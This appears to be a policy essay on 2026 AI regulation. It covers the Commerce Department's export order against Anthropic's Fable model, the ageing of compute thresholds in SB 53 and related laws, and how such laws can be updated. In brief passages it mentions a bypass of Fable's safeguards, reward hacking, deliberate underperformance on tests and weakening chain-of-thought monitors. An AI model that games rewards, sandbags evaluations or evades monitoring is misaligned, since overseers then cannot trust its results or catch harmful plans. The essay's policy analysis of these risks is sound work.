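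The main legal difficulty is whether using a model counts as exporting it. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable customer receives the model's answers, not its weights or code, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers (distillation). Rozenshtein adds that some dangerous answers might themselves count as controlled technology. He also notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

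The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and its reasons came out slowly. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, said that this workaround made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic disputed the danger, reporting in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. The Amazon researchers had also obtained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, which every model Anthropic tested could reproduce.

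Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. There had been no interagency review, and he said none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). He named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another Commerce office, as the body that assesses models. Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested the safeguards used before and after the shutdown and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the original order is hard to explain, but the public has only Anthropic's account of those tests.

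### Why the courts could do little

Most federal agencies must let the public comment on new rules, and a court can strike down a decision that is arbitrary or rests on a misreading of the law. Congress exempted export controls from nearly all of this in Title 50 of the U.S. Code. The remaining option is a narrow challenge called *ultra vires* ("beyond the powers") review.

A textile company from Xinjiang tried this route after Commerce put it on an export blacklist over forced labour, and lost. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo*, Judge Katsas (2022) wrote for the federal appeals court in Washington that a challenger must show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a specific, clear and mandatory prohibition. An ordinary mistake in reading the statute is not enough, and judges give the executive further deference on national security. The court called such a claim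 a Hail Mary pass, meaning a desperate last attempt. Under that standard, a court could let Commerce's reading of "export" stand even if it were wrong.

No court ruled on the Anthropic order. Legion LegalTech sued on 23 June to have it vacated, according to The Next Web. The company dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). A short shutdown can therefore end before a court decides whether it was lawful.

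The shutdown ended through negotiation. The government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic had trained a new safety filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also interrupted harmless coding work more often. The company promised the government early access to important new models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research. Some of those commitments may improve safety, but the two sides settled them in private, while Anthropic was losing customers every day because of the order.

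Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said afterwards that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). The word "approve" suggests licensing, but ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that expressly disclaimed any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements for AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the letter imposed the regime the president had disclaimed.

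The precedent also affects companies that never received a letter. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next laboratory cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew the government had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the executive order's voluntary path. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A developer can still decline a voluntary review, but it now has to consider that the government might restrict its model if it does.

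The government's motives are also open to suspicion. In February, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein reports that officials had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable cyber abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. This doesn't prove retaliation, but Commerce published no criteria outsiders could use to check whether it would have treated another company the same way.

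Critics of heavy regulation can fairly cite this episode as a warning about how officials use a power to stop models, but it is poor evidence against a frontier AI law because none existed. Just Security notes that without broader safety rules, Commerce may have no option except private, one-off directives.

### Secret thresholds and emergency orders

Officials can also have discretion over what a rule covers. The June executive order directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. They do this with classified tests of cyber ability. The NSA administers the tests, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

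There are good reasons for the secrecy. A published test could help attackers, and developers could train their models to stay just below the threshold. The threshold can also track models' real abilities more closely than a fixed amount of training compute can. But people outside the government and the tested companies cannot argue that a classified threshold is too high, as they can with the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's statute, and officials could change the classified one without telling the public. This does little harm while participation is voluntary, but if Congress later made the review compulsory and kept the classified definition, officials would decide in secret which companies the law applied to.

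Such choices can be made informally. Trump was due to sign an earlier draft of the order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). BGR, a lobbying firm, describes the version he signed in June as scaled back.

The proposed emergency powers would all leave more of a record than the June letter did. Anthropic's draft would require the government to persuade a judge before it could stop anything. The FRONTIER Act and the California proposal, which is meant for companies that refuse to contain a dangerous system, would let officials act first and face review afterwards.

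It makes sense for officials to shut a model down before holding a hearing if the danger can spread within hours. Waiting could allow irreparable damage, whereas a mistaken shutdown interrupts customers' service for several days. That reasoning weakens the longer the shutdown lasts, so the date of the hearing matters a great deal. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day limit on provisional orders would not have shortened the Fable shutdown, which lasted 18 days. A hearing in the first week might have, because Commerce would have had to explain why Fable was more dangerous than the weaker models that found the same flaws.

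To issue an order quickly, officials also need to know which company to send it to. OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's disclosure to work out that its own agents were probably responsible. During that time, California could not have ordered the right company to stop, however quickly its law let it act.

### Who decides when no law applies

Supporters of binding law compare these powers with the decisions that companies now make alone. Amodei says Anthropic held its Mythos-class models back from general release between February and June 2026, until it had better cyber safeguards. He believes the early access it gave to selected partners helped many companies secure their systems, and he may be right. But Anthropic chose those partners, and a hospital or foreign government that was not selected had no agency to appeal to. Nothing would have prevented a less careful company from releasing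 a similar model immediately.

A company can also change its own rules. Anthropic rewrote a policy document to drop its pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate, and nobody outside the company had a vote. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. A legislature might have made the same change, but it would normally have had to debate and vote on it in public, and voters could have punished the members who supported it.

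The White House Accord of September 2026 leaves this arrangement mostly in place. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by their boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but a company that ignored it would break no law. Its reputation would suffer if anyone found out, but that would depend on auditors who answer to the company. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology had told Mother Jones in July that she did not expect the risks to be addressed without interventions that change companies' incentives.

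The government can intervene even without a dedicated law, as Anthropic discovered in June. Officials then use whatever older power they can find, with the procedures that come with it. Rozenshtein therefore wants Congress to write meaningful standards and a defined process if the government is going to switch models on and off. Anthropic asked for much the same on the day of the shutdown. On this view, a statute would limit officials as well as companies and give the public some control over both.

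A licence would still give officials more leverage than an emergency order does, because they could use it with every new model. A hostile administration could punish a company just by reviewing its applications slowly. Congress could reduce this danger with deadlines, published reasons and ordinary court review, all of which the export-control system lacked in June. Giving the public an equal hearing would be harder, because a developer refused a licence can easily show a court how it was harmed, while a resident who fears an approved model may struggle to persuade a judge that the approval has harmed anyone yet.

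The table compares four arrangements by the four parts of democratic oversight. The licence is hypothetical and assumes ordinary court review.

| Arrangement | Can the public know? | Can it decide? | Can it contest? | Can it reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Only what companies choose to publish | No; companies decide | No legal claim if a company breaks its promise | No; companies can change course as they like |
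| Licence | Yes, if officials must publish rules and reasons | Yes, through elected legislators and the agency they create | Yes, though a refused developer has the easiest case | Officials can withdraw permission, and legislators can change the law |
| Export order of June 2026 | Very little until the letter leaked | Only through the executive branch | Barely; ordinary court review does not apply | Commerce lifted it after private talks |
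| Audit law | Yes, as far as the law makes findings public | It decides that audits happen; companies decide about models | Usually only the state, against a company that breaks its duties | Only through a later law or lawsuit |

An audit law informs the public without giving it the power to decide, but legislators who have read several years of audits are better placed to design a licensing system or reject one. If Congress creates a licensing office before it has independent evidence, the office will depend on the companies for its first standards, which may be hard to change once the companies have built their businesses around them. If Congress waits for the evidence, the companies keep making the decisions in the meantime. The only compulsory audits of frontier developers enacted so far, in Illinois, will not begin until January 2028.

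## Why training-compute thresholds go out of date

The Illinois audits will apply only to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. If the most dangerous models of 2028 need less than that, the law won't require anyone to audit them. The figure comes from the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, identifies the order's threshold as the first working compute threshold. President Trump revoked the order when he took office, but the state laws kept the figure.

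### Why lawmakers chose training compute

A law aimed at the most capable models needs a way to identify them, preferably before they exist. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the state must weigh when it reviews the definition in SB 53, including whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether someone other than the developer can check the result. Training compute does well on the first two. A company has to reserve chips and electricity in advance, so it knows roughly how large a training run will be before it starts, but it can't test the model's abilities until the model exists.

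Compute has also tracked capability. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for the AI governance research group GovAI, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) writes that models had for years gained new abilities fairly predictably as developers added computing power and data. Worrying abilities were therefore likely to appear first in the largest models, and a compute threshold could cover those models and leave the rest of the industry alone.

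A developer can estimate the compute for a language model's main training run, called pretraining, with a simple rule:

C = 6ND

In the formula *C* = 6*ND*, *C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word), and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. The model performs about two operations per parameter to process a token and about four more to learn from it, which gives the factor of 6. A model with one trillion active parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training data needs 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^26, operations (FLOP). Training it would take roughly 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips 100 days at 40 percent of their top speed.

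SB 53 counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. If a company uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, its model exceeds California's threshold, even though pretraining alone falls well below it.

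### How quickly a fixed number loses its meaning

Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of *g* every year. A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 10^26 ÷ *g*^*t* FLOP after *t* years.

| Years from now | Compute needed if *g* = 3 | Compute needed if *g* = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
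| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

The requirement falls to a tenth, 10^25, after about 2.1 years if *g* is 3 and after about 1.3 years if *g* is 6.

The best-known estimate of *g* comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which examined language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That makes *g* about 2.8, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3, so 3 is close to the central estimate and 6 is a little above the top of the range.

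Their data end before the reasoning models of 2024, and there are signs that *g* has risen since. METR found that the pace at Anthropic had doubled and that growth in training compute did not explain the change, which suggests better methods. The finding covers one company over less than a year, so it can't give a new value of *g* for the industry, but it shows how badly people can misjudge the rate. Zvi recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. A legislature that wrote an assumed value of *g* into a statute would be making the same kind of forecast with less information.

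Just over three years passed between Biden's order in October 2023 and December 2026. If *g* is 3, a capability that would have taken 10^26 FLOP at the start of that period would take about 3 × 10^24 at the end. If *g* is 6, it would take about 4 × 10^23. The first result fits the record reasonably well, since it is close to Epoch AI's compute estimates for several leading Chinese open models.

A new method may help a great deal with programming and hardly at all with biology, so the compute needed for one dangerous skill can fall much faster or slower than the average. The calculation does not account for this, because it treats capability as one quantity and assumes that the compute needed to reach a given level falls at a single rate.

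### Gains that come after pretraining

When California wrote SB 53, training compute was already becoming a less reliable guide to capability for a second reason. Caputo argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that frontier laws largely assumed more capable AI would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time laboratories shifted effort to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

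In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures that show the effect in individual models. He was answering Jakub Pachocki, his counterpart at OpenAI, who had proposed a shared industry speed limit based on pretraining loss. This is a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so a lower number is better, and developers usually reduce it by spending more on pretraining. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index:

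| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. A limit on pretraining loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. Kaplan found the same pattern at Anthropic, where three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. He also warned that a limit on pretraining alone could lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase a score or pursue the wrong goal.

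Kaplan's figures are a stronger objection to Pachocki's proposal than to SB 53, which does count reinforcement learning. But SB 53 counts every operation equally, whether it is used for pretraining or reinforcement learning, and the improvement per operation can be very different. Ord notes that xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining, roughly 10^26 FLOP, and that this doesn't seem to have improved performance much. OpenAI's gains between GPT-4o and o3, by contrast, were large. A company could therefore cross the legal threshold with reinforcement learning that barely improves its model, while another stays under the threshold and produces a better one.

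Caputo's suggestion that pretraining might be "hitting a wall" now looks too strong. Anthropic has scheduled another pretraining run for January 2027, and outsiders expect it to be the company's largest. Larger training runs still improve models, so a compute threshold still identifies some of the models it is meant to cover.

### Inference scaling as a legal problem

Unlike reinforcement learning, inference scaling happens after the developer has finished the model, while someone is using it. Ord cites research suggesting that using ten times as much compute for inference can improve performance as much as using three to ten times as much for pretraining, although the gains often level off after the first few tenfold increases.

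A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP could, with ten times its usual inference compute, perform like one trained with 9 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The top of that range is three times California's threshold, but for legal purposes the model's training compute is still 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

Counting inference toward the legal threshold would not solve this. A model with one trillion active parameters performs about 2 × 10^12 operations for each token it produces. Working through ten million tokens on a single hard problem would take 2 × 10^19 operations, or one five-millionth of 10^26. Adding that would barely change the training total, even if the extra computation greatly improved the answer. If the law instead counted all customers' use of a model, any model would eventually cross the threshold. This one would do so after about 50 trillion tokens, which a popular chatbot could reach through ordinary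 requests for recipes and homework help.

It is also unclear whose conduct the law should regulate. A developer may train and test a model using a modest amount of inference, and a customer with a large budget may then get much more capability from it by using more. Ord points out that OpenAI charged ten times as much for access to the versions of its models that used the most inference. If a model's weights are open, the developer may never learn how much inference others use.

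Inference scaling takes extra compute every time a model is used, which limits how widely it can be applied. If a model needs 100 times as much inference to reach some level of skill, the same stock of chips can run only one hundredth as many copies. Inference scaling is therefore a poor way to automate a whole industry or run a vast fraud. The limit matters less to someone who wants good answers to a few questions about a chemical or biological weapon, and Ord expects inference scaling to make more models usable for that kind of misuse. The main worry about models below the legal threshold is therefore the rare, severe harms that frontier laws were meant to prevent.

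Developers also use inference during training. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI may have produced training data for o3 by running o1 many times. A legal count of training compute might include or omit those runs, depending on whether officials treat them as part of training o3 or as ordinary use of o1.

### Distillation, fine-tuning and scattered training

Distillation is a more serious case of the same problem. A developer can train a small model on a large one's answers and get much of the large model's ability for far less compute. Suppose the large model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and the small one took 10^25. If only the second run counts, the small model is far below California's threshold.

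*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes to close this loophole by counting all the compute a developer uses upstream of the final system. The small model's total would then be 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and the law would cover it. The principle is sensible, but it counts only the developer's own compute. A company that trained its model using a rival's model or open weights would have no large training run of its own to add. The rule could also cover many cheap, weak models because they are derived from a large one. The paper acknowledges that separate requirements for each of them may be redundant, and suggests that policymakers might instead regulate developers or whole families of models.

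Fine-tuning means further training of a finished model, often for one kind of task. It can add a dangerous skill or remove safeguards at a tiny fraction of the original cost, so the amount of compute used is a very poor measure of how much the model has changed. Fine-tuning also makes it harder to decide who is responsible for a model. A rule that adds fine-tuning compute to that of the original run could, if read literally, turn a small firm into a frontier developer. If the firm took an open model trained with 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP and added 3 × 10^24, the total would pass 10^26, though the firm had done only about 3 percent of the work. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute.

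Spreading a training run across several sites doesn't reduce the legal total, because every operation counts wherever it takes place, but it does make the run harder to notice. The example run with 29,000 chips might occupy one large data centre, or six smaller ones with fewer than 5,000 chips each. A disclosure law can still require the developer to report its total. A cap on computing power that relied on officials finding large clusters of chips would be easier to get around, especially as improving methods let developers use smaller clusters.

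### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Until recently most of this rested on estimates by outsiders, because companies rarely say how much compute they use. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that outsiders generally overestimated the computing power behind Claude, according to the Chinese technology news site ITHome. He reportedly said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and some considerably less.

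He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expected AI's growing role in research to speed it up further, even without much larger training runs. He concluded that a training-compute threshold of 10^26 may miss capable models on its own, so rules should also consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. He reportedly added that relying on this threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, although the agents in that case belonged to OpenAI.

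McCandlish gave no total for any single model and no accounting method. A statute has to specify what counts, and that choice can put a model above or below the threshold. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish later filled the largest gap by confirming that the figure includes post-training, which covers reinforcement learning. It is still unclear whether the figure includes the compute used to generate data with other models, or to train a larger model from which a smaller one was distilled. Under the upstream principle, some Claude models below the threshold might move above it.

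"Most" also allows for the strongest models to exceed the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter who replied to backslashN, thinks that Mythos and Fable used more than 10^26 FLOP and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. He guesses 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5, and 1.5 × 10^27 for the pretraining run that Anthropic has postponed until January 2027. If he is right, the threshold still covers Anthropic's best models but misses those just behind them. He also guesses that new methods in 2026 have cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third. If so, a company using them could build a model as good as Fable 5 with about 10^26 FLOP.

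These are one person's guesses, and he had just revised an earlier one. Nesov had estimated that the original training of the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming Anthropic used a low-precision number format that lets a chip perform more operations per second. After the disclosure, he thought it more likely that Anthropic had used a higher-precision format and about half as much hardware. Anyone who estimates the number of operations from the number of chips has to guess the format, and a wrong guess can change the answer by a factor of two or more. This makes the third item on California's list, checking by someone other than the developer, harder. An inspector with access to the company's records could probably verify the total, but a journalist or a rival could not.

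Anthropic had some reason to publicise its efficiency, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public, as ETV Bharat reported in November. But McCandlish used the disclosure to argue for a stricter rule that would cover more of his own company's models. The claim is also consistent with what Anthropic told One Useful Thing in February 2025 for *A new generation of AIs*. It said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. Almost two years later, most of Anthropic's models had become far more capable without crossing that threshold.

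In a statutory finding reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and require further legislation. An analysis from the California State Assembly shows that, during the bill's passage, lawmakers excluded models below the compute threshold to answer opponents. This exclusion was partly a political choice, so better forecasting of *g* would not have prevented it.

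### Ordinary models above the line

A fixed threshold can also come to cover too many models. When SB 53 became law, outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded 10^26 FLOP, according to the Carnegie Endowment. In *How Many AI Models Will Exceed Compute Thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI projected about ten such models by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. As chips become cheaper and companies buy more of them, a training run that was once difficult for the largest laboratories becomes routine for dozens of firms.

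McCandlish's disclosure is a reason to treat that projection cautiously. If outsiders overestimated Anthropic's compute, they may have overestimated other companies' too, and more efficient developers may not need to cross the threshold so soon. An increase is still likely. Ord cites an estimate that the compute used to pretrain leading language models grew about fivefold a year between 2020 and 2024, and even much slower growth would put many more models over a fixed threshold by 2030.

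Whether it would be a mistake to cover those 200 models depends on the threshold's purpose. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2030 will be ordinary for its time, but it will benefit from four more years of better methods. If *g* is 3, it will match a model trained with 81 times as much compute using 2026 methods. If the law is meant to limit an absolute danger, such as a model's ability to help someone make a pathogen, covering the 200 makes sense, because most of them will be more dangerous than today's frontier models. It makes less sense if society's defences have improved by then, or if the law was meant only for the handful of models whose abilities nobody yet understands.

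A compute threshold has to fall each year to track a fixed capability, because methods improve, but it has to rise to cover only the few largest models, because training runs grow. A threshold fixed at 10^26 FLOP does neither, so over time it misses models that have the capability lawmakers feared in 2023 and covers models that are no longer exceptional. Both errors can happen in the same year if an efficient company trains a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP while a less skilled competitor uses 2 × 10^26 on a mediocre one.

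The second error does little harm under SB 53, because the revenue floor exempts a start-up with an unremarkable model from most of the duties. Under a licensing law without such a floor, the same start-up might have to wait months for permission.

### The threshold as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler gave the fullest defence of compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. They argue that a threshold should serve as an initial filter to identify models that need closer scrutiny and trigger duties such as notifying the government, testing the model and assessing its risks, and that the results should then determine what precautions the developer must take. They consider compute the best available measure for this filter because it correlates with capability, developers can calculate it early and outsiders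 can verify it. They also expect regulators to update the threshold and combine it with other measures as the technology changes.

This handles over-inclusion well. If a weak model exceeds the threshold, its developer files a notice and runs some tests, and if the tests find nothing alarming, nothing more is required. The EU AI Act works partly this way, since a provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP may present arguments that it does not pose systemic risk.

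Using a compute threshold as a first filter addresses over-inclusion better than under-inclusion. Closer review can clear a harmless model that the threshold catches, but a dangerous model below the threshold may never be reviewed. In California, for example, no one has a legal duty to look more closely at a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The filter should therefore be set low enough to catch more models than seem necessary, yet the state laws set theirs ten times higher than the EU did.

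The defence applies to some rules better than others. Disclosure and audit laws can use compute to select developers for closer examination, but a cap on computing power prohibits every training run above the limit, including those that would have been harmless. If methods become three times as efficient each year, then after two years developers under a cap of 10^26 FLOP can build models that would have taken 9 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. BackslashN raised this concern about international agreements that would monitor large computing clusters. One such proposal, Plan A, would let developers publish their algorithmic advances, on the assumption that every cluster powerful enough to exploit them would be monitored. That assumption fails once frontier training fits on clusters too small to monitor. Another commenter concluded that covert projects would be easier than the plan allowed for, so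 a pause could not last as long.

The risk of thresholds going out of date is therefore a more serious objection to the heaviest regulations than to the light laws now in force. An outdated cap lets through the systems it was meant to stop, which is worse than the gap in officials' knowledge left by an outdated filter.

### Lowering the line to 10^25

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the bill's threshold of 10^26 FLOP a starting point. Since June 2026 it has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP, according to ITHome. McCandlish said the change could affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because the company believes it trains more efficiently, though he acknowledged he could not see their figures. He thought that would be reasonable.

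Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would cover many of the models that the present one misses, and the change would be easy to adopt. The proposal applies only to large developers, and companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe already have to compare their training runs with 10^25. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, against 45 to 148 above 10^26. The lower threshold would therefore roughly double the number of covered models, but a much smaller number of companies would be responsible for them, and the extra work for each model would consist mostly of reports and tests that careful developers already do.

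The improvement would not last. By the earlier calculation, cutting the threshold tenfold offsets 2.1 years of progress if *g* is 3 and 1.3 years if *g* is 6. Counting from December 2026, training a model equivalent to one that now takes 10^26 FLOP would fall below the new threshold in about January 2029 in the first case and March 2028 in the second. If California adopted the new threshold from January 2028, it would be fully useful for a year in the first case and less than three months in the second.

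Part of the cut would also offset progress that has already happened. With *g* at 3, California would have to lower its threshold to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to cover the capabilities that required 10^26 in October 2023. A threshold of 10^25 is three times too high for that, and with *g* at 6 it is about 25 times too high. California may not want to restore the old standard, since models that seemed alarming in 2023, before they existed, have since become familiar. But if it wants the threshold to keep any constant meaning, it will need a way to revise the number every year or two, or a trigger based on something other than compute.

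## How other rules age, and how law can be updated

A law would still age if it replaced the compute threshold with some other trigger. Legislators could name a test of the model's abilities, require a particular safety technique, or attach duties to an event such as a model's release. Each choice relies on facts about AI when the law is written, and several such facts have changed within about a year.

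### Tests that stop working

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that Epoch AI uses to measure how well models reason, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of the 50 problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43 problems, missing one. According to the Chinese technology site QbitAI, Epoch then declared the tier saturated because its scores no longer distinguished between strong models.

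Suppose a California legislator had introduced a bill in January 2026 requiring an outside audit of any model that scored above 50 percent on FrontierMath's Tier 4. As an ordinary bill, it would have taken effect in January 2027, four months after the test stopped being useful. It would still have covered the strongest models, but auditors could not have used the scores to tell which of them needed the most attention. The bill would also have had to specify a version of the test, because Epoch replaced the original problems in June 2026 to fix errors that affected 42 percent of FrontierMath as a whole.

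SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair real software, failed in a different way. OpenAI said in February 2026 that it was no longer a good measure of coding ability. The company had audited 138 of the 500 problems, choosing ones that models often got wrong, and found that at least 59.4 percent of them (about 82) had checks that rejected correct solutions. Frontier models had also seen some of the problems during training. If a law had set a threshold score on this test, a model could have missed it because the checks were wrong, or reached it by remembering the answers. A legal threshold would also give developers a new reason to train for the test, or to make a model do badly on it if a high score brought extra duties.

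### Techniques that become less reliable

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can use a second program to search that text for signs that the model plans to cheat or cause harm. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its model's written reasoning had become less reliable to monitor. If a 2025 law had required this kind of monitoring, a company could still comply by running the same program, even if it now caught fewer harmful plans. For example, if the program once caught 90 of every 100 harmful plans and now caught 60, four times as many would get through.

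Naming a technique in law can sometimes help to keep it working. For example, a company's training methods partly determine how readable its model's reasoning is, so a duty to keep the reasoning readable would discourage methods that make it less readable. But the same duty could block a better safety method that needed unreadable reasoning.

Legislators can avoid the choice by requiring "reasonable measures". That wording lasts longer, but an article in Lawfare on a California chatbot law points out that what counts as reasonable often depends on what most companies already do. A company that knows this has less incentive to do more. The article suggests that the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which oversees the statute, could publish guidance on matters such as acceptable error rates, though someone would have to keep it up to date.

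### Categories that no longer fit

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). These terms suit a product that a company finishes and then sells unchanged.

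Released models keep changing, much as internal ones do. If monthly updates each improved a model by 5 percent on some measure, it would be about 80 percent better after a year, yet SB 53 leaves large developers to decide whether any of the updates was substantial. The word "model" is also ambiguous. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shared an underlying model but had very different safeguards, so test results for one could be a poor guide to the danger of the other.

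Lawmakers have sometimes had to change a bill's categories before it became law. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, sorted AI systems mainly by their intended purpose. ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022, had no single purpose, and lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models before they adopted the Act in 2024. The FRONTIER Act needed a similar change within four months. Representative Trahan's updated version added a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines*. Such changes are easy while a bill is a draft, but after enactment they usually require another law.

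### How long a new law takes

California legislators could propose new bills from 7 December 2026, according to CalMatters. By default, a law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, almost 13 months after bills could first be proposed. For comparison, the maths benchmark FrontierMath Tier 4 went from nearly unsolved to saturated in 14 months. An urgency measure would avoid the wait, but it needs a two-thirds majority in both houses. Democrats hold that majority, but Wiblin warns that needing so many votes would make the strongest rules harder to pass.

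The EU took about eight months to postpone some of the AI Act's deadlines. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. According to the National Law Review, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, and moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The high-risk duties will therefore begin more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the Act.

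### How SB 53 lost its faster procedure

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models with power to change by regulation which models the law covered. An early version of SB 53 would have let the state's attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" to keep pace with technology, according to a July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators removed that power in September 2025 in response to the bill's opponents.

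Instead, the California Department of Technology must report to the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether and how to update the law's main definitions. The department has to consult academics, companies and open-source developers, and consider the standards of other governments. It may recommend a different number or a different kind of trigger, such as one based on a model's capabilities. This follows advice from the experts Newsom convened after his veto. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended having a way to replace the metrics as well as adjust them.

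Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes this arrangement as adaptable but notes that the legislature must adopt any update. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, which prefers SB 53 to the heavier SB 1047, argues that the law's value will depend on whether California keeps updating its definition of the frontier. If the department recommends a lower compute threshold in January 2027 and legislators agree that year, the change will ordinarily apply from January 2028, or from January 2029 if they wait for the next report.

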